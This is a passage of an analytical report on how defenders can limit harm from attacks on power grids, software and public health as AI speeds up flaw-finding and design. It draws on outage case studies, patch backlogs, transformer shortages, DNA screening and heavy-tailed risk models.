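In other ways the model is pessimistic, since it assumes that attackers know everything about the grid, and defenders can benefit from secrecy. In the paper's model of a border patrol, visible improvements raised the chance of detecting an intruder from 4% to at most 11%, while hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%. Brown and colleagues warn that intruders would eventually learn about the hidden measures.

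They still conclude that the coverage problem gives attackers the advantage against infrastructure. Companies have also built their networks to be cheap to run, so the networks often have few spare routes. Hardening can be expensive, but extra transmission capacity might partly pay for itself by letting companies trade more electricity.

### Restoring power before repairing the damage

On January 3, 2026, arsonists burned the power cables on a bridge in southwest Berlin. About 100,000 people and 74 care homes lost power in the city's longest outage since 1945, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). The grid company restored power to everyone within 100 hours, mainly by building a temporary line, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026). The company expected the permanent repairs to take until the end of the year.

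*Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) measures resilience by how much function a system loses in a disruption. By that standard, Berlin recovered in four days, even though the original cables would be out of use for about a year.

The city also protected the people in most danger first. All 74 care homes had power again by January 6, when about 24,700 households were still without it, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026). Emergency aid can prevent deaths while the power is still out. RTÉ (2026) reports that volunteers from a federal agency set up emergency generators, soldiers helped refuel them, and the Red Cross opened heated shelters with beds.

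Hackers caused a shorter outage in Ukraine in December 2015. They broke into the control systems of three power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, but workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. Manual operation worked because the power equipment was mostly undamaged. The companies had to keep running some substations by hand for months while they rebuilt their computer systems.

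| Outage | Main cause | Who lost power | Time until nearly all had it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Hackers switched off substations | 225,000 customers | About 6 hours |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Plants disconnected themselves | Nearly everyone on the mainland | 12 to 19 hours |
| Berlin, 2026 | Arson destroyed cables | 100,000 people | About 4 days |

The Iberian outage was by far the largest of the three, but it ended much sooner than Berlin's because most of the equipment still worked. Restarting a grid is difficult because most power plants need electricity to start. Operators begin with a few plants that can start on their own, build small islands around them, and then join the islands together. According to Power Peak Digest, some of the first attempts in Spain and Portugal failed and certain lines kept shutting off. Power from France helped Red Eléctrica get its first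 substation running again at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. It had restored 99.95% of demand by seven the next morning.

Fast repair is less effective against an enemy who keeps attacking. Since October 2022 Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power plants and substations, often hitting sites that crews had already repaired, and Ukrainians have had to live with long periods of rolling blackouts. Over time, the average number of sites out of service is

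sites out of service = sites disabled per month × months to repair each one

If attackers disable two substations a month and each takes a month to repair, an average of two are out of service at any time. If each takes two years, the number eventually rises to 48. Halving either the number of successful attacks or the repair time would halve the number out of service, so preventing attacks and speeding up repairs are about equally valuable in a long campaign.

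### Spare transformers

Two years is a realistic wait for a large transformer. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (NIAC, 2024), by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, reported that buyers had to wait two to four years, compared with months as recently as 2020. The delays continued in 2026. *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (ESS News, May 2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity models. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, November 2026) put the typical wait for transformers in general at more than two years, up from about six months four years earlier.

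Tuddenham also cites a study by Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University, who expect the United States to be almost 15% short of the transformers it needs over the next four years if demand for electricity stays high. A severe trade disruption could increase the shortage to about 25%. Only one American mill makes the special steel that large transformers require, so a conflict that led to attacks on the grid could also cut off the supply of replacements.

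Spare transformers can reduce the wait for a replacement from years to days. In a 2012 test, a US government project moved a set of emergency transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. But companies usually order transformers to fit a particular site, so a spare for one may not work at another. Suppose a region uses ten designs and keeps one spare of each. If attackers destroy three transformers of the same design, crews can replace one right away, but the other two sites may have to wait for years. If the spares were interchangeable, crews could use them to replace any ten transformers.

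Dvorkin and Yao recommend more standardized designs for this reason. A shared pool of standard spares is a broad defense because it covers every site that could use them. It would still run out if attackers destroyed more transformers than the pool contained.

Long delivery times also help defenders decide what to harden. Crews can reroute power around a burned cable in days, so it may be cheaper to prepare for that damage than to guard every cable. A large transformer with no spare is a better candidate for walls and guards, because losing it could cause a shortage lasting years.

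### Slow patches and small operators

Power companies and water utilities use industrial control systems, the computers that open valves, start pumps and operate switches. A water utility can't stop its pumps every time a security update comes out, and the operator or manufacturer has to check that an update won't disrupt the equipment. Many of these systems are decades old, and some devices no longer get updates at all.

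If a plant installs updates only during maintenance every 90 days, and updates come out at random times, flaws stay open for an average of 45 days after a fix is available. With yearly maintenance, the average is six months. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs, so these delays become more dangerous as AI finds flaws faster.

Faster patching has its own risks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a week of failures in November 2026 that seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The failures affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), among others, and the US government saw no sign of an attack. According to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), the FAA reported 12,462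 canceled flights on November 13 alone, and a separate Microsoft outage lasted almost 24 hours.

An operator can limit the risk of a bad update by updating in stages. If it starts with 10 of its 1,000 controllers, a bad update can stop only those 10, though the other 990 stay vulnerable in the meantime. The operator can also disconnect old devices from the internet, which blocks many attacks without any update.

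Small operators often lack the staff to harden their systems or restore them quickly. In August 2026, UK newspapers reported that Iran-linked hackers had shut down an unnamed small power generator for four days (Tracey, 2026, *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days*). *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026) places the shutdown within a wave of attacks on vulnerable industrial devices in the water and energy sectors. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* argues that a few basic defenses can prevent such low-effort attacks. Nozomi sells security products to such operators, but its advice is inexpensive to follow.

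A national grid can easily do without one small generator. The greater worry is that attackers could repeat the method at many sites, which Townsend (2026) also raises in *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*. If 500 generators of 5 MW each had the same flaw and shut down together, the grid would lose 2,500 MW, more than the 2,010 MW that disconnected in the first three steps of the Iberian collapse. The effect would depend on the condition of the grid at the time. Each owner might reasonably decide that its own generator was too small to be worth protecting, yet the country could still be at risk.

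Small utilities are also at a disadvantage after an attack. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to deliver transformers first to whoever pays most, and asks, "Will it be a mom-and-pop utility or a big data center corporation?" A public reserve of spares would help the utilities that are outbid.

### When shared software delays repair

Fast repair probably saves more lives than trying to make every component invulnerable, as long as the damage is local and crews, generators and spare parts can come from places that still have power. During their blackouts, Berlin could get help from the rest of Germany and Spain could get it from France.

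A flaw in shared software can disable sites in many regions at once, leaving neighboring regions that use the same software with no repair crews to lend. Suppose a region has 20 crews, and each can restore one site a day. If an attack disables 20 sites, the crews can restore them all in a day. If it exploits a flaw in shared software and disables 2,000, the last site has to wait 100 days. Hospital generators would run out of fuel before then unless someone could keep delivering it.

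On the other hand, people can copy a software fix much faster than they can build a transformer. If the 2,000 sites could receive updates remotely, they might all recover nearly as fast as 20. But remote updates don't always work. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in less than 90 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start, so workers had to fix them one at a time, and some airlines needed days to recover. Recovery would take even longer if attackers used the software to damage physical equipment, because the sites would also need replacement parts.

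Ukrainian workers avoided this problem in 2015 because they could switch the power back on without the companies' computers. A utility that can run its pumps and switches by hand can restore at least some service while it waits for a software fix. But it needs enough people to send to every site, radios that work when the telephone network is down, and equipment that still has manual controls. Manual operation becomes less reliable as companies automate more sites and keep fewer workers who know how to run them by hand.

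## Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

AI should help defenders most in software, because a finished software fix is far easier to copy than a vaccine or an electrical transformer. Defenders have to find a threat or weakness, design a remedy, make it, and deploy it. AI speeds up the first two steps much more than the last two. A software fix takes almost no time to make once it has been designed, so deployment is the main remaining obstacle. In medicine, both making and deploying a remedy can take months.

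After defenders write a fix, users must install it, a step attackers can skip. Suppose both sides find a software flaw on the same day, and each needs 20 days to write an attack or a fix. If users then take 60 days to install the fix, attackers can exploit the flaw for 60 days. If AI cuts the writing time to two days for both sides, attackers still have 60 days, and they can start 18 days sooner. Defenders can shorten that period only by finding the flaw first or by getting users to install the fix faster.

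### A record number of software flaws

On October 13, 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 security flaws, more than it had fixed in any full year before 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). In September it had fixed nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual monthly number. Microsoft credits large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with finding so many flaws.

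Researchers and companies registered more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to VulnCheck figures cited in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck, a security company, says researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help.

Loupia reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed fairly steady. According to *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA*, VulnCheck puts the share at 1.3% for flaws that AI finds, about the same as for flaws found in other ways. But if the share stays the same while the total number of recorded flaws doubles, attackers are exploiting twice as many.

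Defenders can save a lot of work by fixing exploited flaws first. By October 2026, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year, but only 26 flaws in its products had been added to CISA's public catalog of exploited flaws in that time. But a flaw enters the catalog only after somebody has used it in an attack, so the catalog can't protect the first victims.

### Why fixing falls behind

The most detailed public record of AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives its strongest models to organizations that defend important software. Anthropic also uses the models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026).

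| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counts 217 fixed flaws and another 4,866 that were reported but not marked as fixed. Anthropic counts 629 fixed flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the totals differ because VulnCheck uses the status of each entry in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Maintainers have fixed about 4% of the reported flaws by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's. Neither count includes flaws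 that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products.

The gap between findings and fixes is growing by either count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November but marked only 15 more as fixed. Anthropic's own total of fixes rose by 208 over about the same period, which is one fix for every 57 new findings.

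AI can search hundreds of programs for flaws at once, but each report goes to the few people who understand that program. They have to reproduce the flaw, decide whether an attacker could reach it, check whether somebody has already reported it, and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly.

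Suppose a project's maintainers can handle five reports a week but start receiving 50. The backlog grows by 45 a week. After ten weeks they have 450 unread reports, and a new one has to wait 90 weeks. Finding flaws faster would only lengthen the wait.

Mistaken reports take up the same scarce time. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool that much software uses to transfer data. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 reports from Anthropic that curl has published, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six as minor, and nine were undecided. Claude also tends to overrate how serious flaws are. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude classified 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

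The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Human review seems to make the reports much more useful. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search, checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. At that pace, though, it could never cover thousands of projects.

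By May 2026 Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unreviewed bug reports at their request. In October it launched a scanner that sends such reports to open-source projects that sign up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Skipping the review gets the reports out sooner but leaves the maintainers to check them.

Organizations that control their own software and can pay people to repair it have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing an Anthropic model. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Much of the delay in open-source software therefore comes from a shortage of people with the time and authority to make repairs, which money could reduce.

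The ledger also has some evidence on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws, which Lohn's thought experiment left open. More than 1,600 of its 7,349 entries are duplicates, and maintainers had already fixed at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own search found more than once, but separate searches seem to find the same flaws often. Defenders who fix flaws quickly are therefore probably removing ones that attackers would have found, but attackers may also find the thousands of known flaws still waiting for a fix.

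### What AI can repair by itself

AI can fix software flaws as well as find them. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems worked without human help for about six days. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. The systems found 54 of them and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted fixes in an average of 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task.

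In the final, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and fixed 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and fixed 11 of them. All 11 were in Java software, and the systems fixed none of the six in C, according to CyberScoop. Much of the software that runs physical equipment is written in C.

The competition was easier than ordinary maintenance in some ways. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organizers gave each system ready-made programs for feeding test inputs into the software. The scoring was also lenient. A team whose submissions were right only half the time lost 6% of its score on a challenge, but a volunteer who gets 50 reports of that quality has to work through 25 wrong ones. But AI models have improved a lot since the competition, so the results probably understate what automated repair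 can do now.

A software fix protects people only once they install it. Health care organizations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official quoted by CISO2CISO. If AI wrote every fix instantly instead of in 45 minutes, a typical hospital would be protected only 45 minutes sooner. Unpatched flaws have become attackers' main way in, according to a Verizon report described in Le Monde Informatique's *Les failles non corrigées deviennent le principal vecteur d'attaque*.

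Large batches of fixes can slow installation further, because companies often test each update before putting it on their networks. A team that could test 100 Microsoft fixes a month had 1,400 to test in October. AI could do some of that testing, but power and water companies may still have to wait to install fixes until they can safely stop their equipment.

### Designing viruses and designing drugs

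The same AI tools can help people design drugs and alter viruses. Scientists have already grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory, which Guerra considers a reason to build several layers of defense now. Kaelber says AI already outperforms experts at some design tasks and lets moderately skilled people change how existing viruses behave, but he doesn't think it can invent a virus from nothing. His position is between those of people who expect AI to invent a virus that destroys civilization and biologists who think it adds nothing to what experts can do.

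Kaelber expects AI to produce cures before it produces harm. A biotechnology company recently used AI to redesign the shell of a harmless virus so that the virus could carry genes into the brain, which might help treat Huntington's disease. Drug companies have strong reasons to pay for such work, and they don't have to hide it as attackers do.

Defenders and attackers have to meet different standards. AI has made designed proteins hundreds of times more likely to bind to their targets, but for a drug company, binding is an early step. The drug must also be safe, reach the right part of the body and work in sick people. An attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval, but one who can't run trials may not know whether an altered virus would spread among people at all, and a design that looks good on a computer can fail for many reasons.

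AI's advantage to defenders may be clearer in detection. AI already does much of the routine review of suspicious sequences for SecureBio's monitoring network. AI companies can also watch for misuse of their own models. According to Kaelber, Anthropic has reported five cases of people who hid which country they were in and asked Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Such monitoring can find a plot before anyone has made anything, but only if the plotters use a monitored model.

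### Whether checking is easier than creating

Some people expect AI to favor defenders because recognizing a threat seems easier than creating one. A skilled team might need months to design a harmful protein, while a DNA supplier can check an order against a list of known threats in seconds.

The argument works best when there is a clear test. If someone reports a software flaw and supplies an input that makes the program crash, anyone can confirm the flaw by running the program on that input. The systems in DARPA's challenge earned points for supplying such inputs. Mathematical proofs offer an even stronger check. If AI writes a program along with a proof that certain kinds of flaw can't occur in it, a computer can verify the proof quickly. The result covers every possible input, but only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to rule out.

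Dangers that nobody has seen before are much harder to check for. An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, points out that DNA screening looks for matches with known pathogens, while AI can design proteins that don't resemble any of them. The article therefore calls the US government's emphasis on screening and access controls understandable but insufficient.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists found that the screening software DNA suppliers used could miss AI-redesigned versions of known harmful proteins. The team worked only on computers. They told the software's developers before publishing, and most of the developers improved their products. The new versions caught nearly all the designs that seemed most likely to work. Defenders found this weakness first and repaired much of it before most people knew about it,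 partly because the designs were variants of known harmful proteins. A harmful protein unlike any known one would be harder for the software to detect.

Checking can also take more time in total than designing an attack, even when each check is quick. Suppose an attacker spends 1,000 hours designing a dangerous sequence, a supplier spends one minute checking each order, and one order in a million is dangerous. Suppliers would spend nearly 17,000 hours on checks for every dangerous order. This is the coverage problem again, since the defender has to examine every order to find the dangerous one. AI could reduce the time for an ordinary check to almost nothing, and then most of the remaining work would be unclear cases that need a biologist's judgment.

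For now, producing a plausible warning is often much easier than deciding whether it is correct. In Project Glasswing, for example, Claude found possible flaws so quickly that outside firms had reviewed only 17% of them by November 2026. Checking may catch up if AI gets better at ruling out false reports.

### Steps that AI barely speeds up

Design already took up only a small part of the time needed to develop the first COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorized the vaccine 11 months later, and nearly all of that time went into testing it and preparing to manufacture it.

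Suppose a future vaccine takes 10 days to design, 60 to test, and 60 to manufacture and distribute. If AI cuts the design time to one day, the total falls only from 130 days to 121. Saving nine days is still valuable when infections double every five days, because unchecked infections would grow about 3.5-fold in that time. But halving the testing time would save 30 days, in which infections would grow 64-fold.

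A vaccine trial can't end until enough volunteers have caught the disease. If researchers need 150 infections among 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers, the trial takes one month when 1% of them catch the disease each month, but ten months when only 0.1% do. AI might help by predicting where the outbreak will grow and suggesting where to recruit, but it can't make the disease spread faster. Researchers can instead measure volunteers' immune responses, which is faster, but for a new disease they may not know which responses protect people.

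AI can sometimes make later steps, such as manufacturing and distribution, easier by changing a drug's design. It could look for a drug that existing factories can produce, or one that doesn't need refrigeration. It can't supply missing vials, ingredients or trained workers during an emergency, although it might help officials notice such shortages years earlier.

Physical repair has similar limits. After the arson in Berlin, AI might have helped engineers choose the route for the temporary power line, but crews still had to build it. Better planning can also show which crews and spare parts would save the most time, but someone has to pay for them before an attack, when they may seem unnecessary.

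Public consent may be the hardest step to speed up. If a disease has a reproduction number of 3 and half of the population takes a perfectly effective vaccine, the number falls to 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing. Many people might hesitate to take a vaccine that AI designed in a day and doctors tested in a month, so a faster program could lose some of its benefit unless officials had already earned their trust. AI can translate advice and answer questions at any hour, but people who distrust the government may also distrust its chatbot.

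### Who gets the strongest models first

Giving defenders early access to new AI models could let them find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. It expected other companies to develop similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix important software before then. Within about a month, Anthropic and these organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

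Access has since widened. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic was expanding the program by June. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company reorganized access for defenders into three tiers in October. According to Kovacs, Anthropic also started a program with 11 firms to bring Claude to people who defend industrial systems. This could help small utilities, which rarely have experts to run such searches.

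Giving more defenders early access also creates more places where someone could steal or misuse the model. But if access stays narrow, most of the benefit may go to large companies that already have good security teams, while the volunteers who maintain shared software receive reports faster than they can read them.

The head start has to last long enough for people to install the fixes. If writing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes users 60 to 90 days, defenders need about two and a half to three and a half months. Health care, which takes 491 days, would need nearly a year and a half. A six-month head start would protect a typical company but leave a typical hospital exposed for almost another year. Early access would help hospitals more if it came with money and staff to install updates.

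Public disclosure can end defenders' head start early. Researchers usually publish a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix comes out. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws using AI, and it may push maintainers to act faster. But organizations that take 60 to 90 days to install a fix would still be vulnerable when the details became public.

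Early access is likely to help defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Kaelber argues that slowing or restricting the most advanced general models would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks, because chatbots aren't the most important AI tools for designing biological molecules. Researchers publish many of the specialized tools for this work openly, so defenders often get them at the same time as everyone else.

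Even if defenders got a biological design tool a year early, they couldn't distribute immunity the way a company distributes a software update. They could use the year to test drugs against whole families of viruses, improve DNA screening and prepare factories. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio pays for this kind of practical work.

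## Whether defense can cap the worst outcomes

Defense can make successful attacks rarer, reduce the harm from each attack by some proportion, or cap the harm any single attack can do. A vaccine that arrives nine days sooner saves lives, but it doesn't cap the number of people an attack could kill.

Intelligence work and DNA screening mainly make successful attacks rarer. The layers in Lohn's model also only make them rarer, because an attack that gets past every layer does as much damage as it would have without them. An antidote that saves half of a nerve agent's victims halves the harm, as long as the supply lasts. Storing four tons of a toxic chemical instead of 40 caps the harm, because nobody can release more than the tank holds.

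### An example with a heavy tail

An illustrative example with invented figures shows how much these effects can differ. Every successful attack kills at least 1,000 people, and the death toll X follows a Pareto distribution, a standard curve for quantities in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest:

P(X > x) = (x / 1,000)^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly large tolls become rare. If a is 1, an attack is ten times less likely to kill more than 10 million people than to kill more than 1 million. If a is 0.5, it is only about three times less likely, so the tail is heavier. With no cap, the average toll would be infinite in both cases. With a cap of C deaths, the average is

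- 1,000 + 2,000 × (√(C/1,000) − 1) if a = 0.5
- 1,000 + 1,000 × ln(C/1,000) if a = 1

The table starts from a cap of one billion deaths and compares several improvements. Each figure is an average for one attack that would succeed without the improvement.

| Defense | Expected deaths, a = 0.5 | Expected deaths, a = 1 | Chance of over 1 million deaths, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one billion only | 2.0 million | 14,800 | 3.2% |
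| Stops half of attacks | 1.0 million | 7,400 | 1.6% |
| Halves the deaths in every attack | 1.0 million | 7,400 | 2.2% |
| Lowers the cap to one million | 62,000 | 7,900 | 0% |
| Lowers the cap to one million, but fails one time in ten | 256,000 | 8,600 | 0.3% |

With the heavier tail, the lower cap changes the result of only about 3% of attacks but prevents 97% of the expected deaths. Half of the original 2.0 million expected deaths come from the one attack in 1,000 that reaches a billion deaths. When a is 1, the same cap prevents slightly fewer expected deaths than stopping half of attacks would.

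With a heavy tail, the reliability of a cap matters more than its level. If the lower cap of one million deaths fails one time in ten, the failures account for 78% of the 256,000 expected deaths. Lowering the cap again, to 100,000 deaths, would reduce the expected toll only to 217,000, while halving the failure rate of the one-million cap would reduce it to 159,000.

### How heavy the real tail is

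The value of 0.5 has some support. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites earlier estimates that put the exponent at about 0.5 for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons and 0.41 for war. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War show a similar pattern. They caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

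The data on terrorism are very sparse, however. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie discuss, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. They extend the curve to attacks that kill 5 billion people, a method they call naive. It assumes that the same pattern holds at every scale, but a chemical attack would run out of chemical long before it killed that many people.

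*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few epidemics were enormous. The Black Death killed about 137.5 million people, and the same share of today's world population would be about 2.7 billion.

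No disease can kill more people than are alive, so the average toll has to be finite. But no recorded toll comes close to the 7.7 billion people alive in 2020, so the records look much as they would if there were no limit. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that a toll of 7.7 billion lies at infinity, fit a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched data, and convert the results back. For epidemics that kill more than about 200,000 people, they estimate an average toll of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the records. The recorded average is too low because the records probably don't include the worst epidemics that could happen.

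Their result is equivalent to a value of about 0.6 for a. The margin of error includes both 0.5 and 1, so we can't tell from the records whether a cap would prevent nearly all the expected deaths or only about half.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the same data and found that a log-normal curve, whose average is finite even without a cap, could explain them equally well. The log-normal curve was significantly better than a power law, the kind of curve in the Pareto example, except for the 21 largest epidemics, which each killed more than about 350,000 people. Simulated log-normal data also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average.

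This matters less in practice than it seems to. With tolls capped at the world's population, Corral's curve still implies an average of about 14 million deaths per epidemic, almost three times the recorded average. But nearly all these epidemics were natural, and many happened before modern medicine, so neither curve is much help in estimating how often a deliberate attack would reach the tail.

### The epidemic threshold

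People can cap a contagious outbreak by holding its reproduction number, R, below the epidemic threshold of 1. One introduction then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, according to *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009). This total includes the original case, the R people it infects on average, the R² they infect, and so on.

Above the threshold, an outbreak may still die out by chance, with a probability of 1/R if it starts from one case. If it takes off and nobody intervenes, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies an equation given in *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009):

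1 − z = e^(−Rz)

The left side is the share of people who escape infection. The right side is the chance of escaping, which falls as more people catch the disease. The equation assumes that everyone starts out susceptible and that people mix evenly.

| Reproduction number | Chance that one case starts a large outbreak | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 2 cases on average |
| 0.9 | 0% | 10 cases on average |
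| 1.2 | 17% | 31% of the population, if it takes off |
| 2 | 50% | 80% of the population, if it takes off |
| 3 | 67% | 94% of the population, if it takes off |

If clean air and respirators cut the reproduction number from 3 to 1.2, a single introduction could still infect about 107 million Americans. If they cut it to 0.9, a single introduction would infect ten people on average. Broad defenses can therefore cap the size of an outbreak, but only if they bring the reproduction number below 1.

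Below the threshold, a contagious pathogen acts more like a chemical, because the harm is proportional to the size of the attack. At a reproduction number of 0.9, an attack that infects 1,000 people leads to about 10,000 cases in total. If the defenses start only after an alarm, the cap can't be lower than the number of people infected by then, which was 8 million in the earlier example about detection.

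Defenders need to keep the reproduction number well below the epidemic threshold of 1, because outbreaks near it vary greatly in size. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky show in *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold* that when the number is exactly 1, outbreak sizes have the same heavy tail as the Pareto example with a = 0.5. The tail ends when the disease starts to run out of susceptible people, at a size that grows with the population to the power of two-thirds. For 8 billion people, that is on the order of 4 million cases. *Modeling Control Strategies of Respiratory Pathogens* shows that outbreak sizes also vary more near the threshold in a simulated city, and recommends bringing populations substantially below it.

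A pathogen just below the threshold also has more chances to adapt. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated animal viruses that needed several mutations to spread well among people. Viruses that had reached a reproduction number of 0.9 caused longer chains of infection, and each new patient gave the virus another opportunity to mutate. These larger outbreaks can at least serve as a warning, but there was almost no warning when a virus needed all its mutations together. In one simulation, a virus died out thousands of times before it took off, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks exceeded two cases.

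People also have to keep using the defenses. If the reproduction number is 3 without them and each round of transmission takes five days, a 30-day lapse multiplies new infections by 729 while most people are still susceptible. If people then bring the reproduction number down to 0.9, new infections take about ten months to fall back to their earlier level, compared with about seven weeks at 0.5.

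In RAND's plan for its fast scenario, Patel and colleagues aim only to keep half of the vital workers uninfected until a vaccine arrives on day 130, which falls short of a cap on the worst outcomes. The plan would meet that target even if the disease killed nearly 8 million of those workers. If the vaccine came on day 200 instead, infections that doubled every 5.7 days, as the plan allows, would have time to double 12 more times, enough to reach nearly everyone. The proposed respirators and air cleaners might stop the disease altogether, but the target doesn't require that.

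### Attackers who strike again

A cap on the harm from one attack doesn't limit the harm from a series of them. Danzig (2009), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It*, calls this problem "reload." Even a nuclear explosion would probably be a single event, after which the country could concentrate on recovery. But an attacker with a biological weapon could be far away before anyone noticed the attack, and could still have enough material for another.

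Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, imagines attacks on New York, Washington, San Francisco and St. Louis, followed by another on New York. Each city's recovery plan depends on supplies from elsewhere in the country, but once several cities had been hit, the others would expect to be next and might need those supplies themselves. Danzig thinks the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have closed the US postal system if they had kept coming.

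Repeated attacks are a particular problem for medicines, because patients use them up. If a stockpile can treat 10 million people and each attack requires treating 4 million, it covers two attacks and half of a third. If factories can replace 1 million treatments a month, the country can keep up with an attack every four months but not every month. This is much less of a problem for air cleaners and reusable respirators, although people eventually have to replace the filters.

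Catching attackers limits the total harm from a campaign. An attacker who never stops voluntarily makes an average of ten attacks if each carries a 10% chance of arrest, and two if the chance is 50%. The FBI took about seven years to identify the source of the 2001 anthrax letters, and Danzig notes that it succeeded partly through luck, because the attacker had submitted a matching sample in response to a subpoena.

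Simultaneous attacks strain supplies in the same way and also leave less time to replace them. With a contagious disease, they make it less likely that every outbreak will die out by chance. At a reproduction number of 1.5, a single case has a 33% chance of starting a large outbreak, while ten separate cases have a 98% chance of starting at least one. *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?* (2025) calculates that even among just 32 susceptible people, with a reproduction number of 1.2, an outbreak stays small 70% of the time if it starts with one case but only 39% if it starts with two. When the reproduction number is below 1, ten times as many starting cases lead to about ten times as many infections, so total infections are still capped, but at a higher level.

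### Attacks that disable the defense

In the Pareto example, the cap fails at random, but attackers may be able to choose an agent that defeats it. If one agent in ten can defeat the cap, and attackers know which one and can obtain it, they will use it every time. Expected deaths then return to 2.0 million, the same as without the lower cap. Tests against typical agents can therefore make a defense look much more reliable than it would be against a well-informed attacker.

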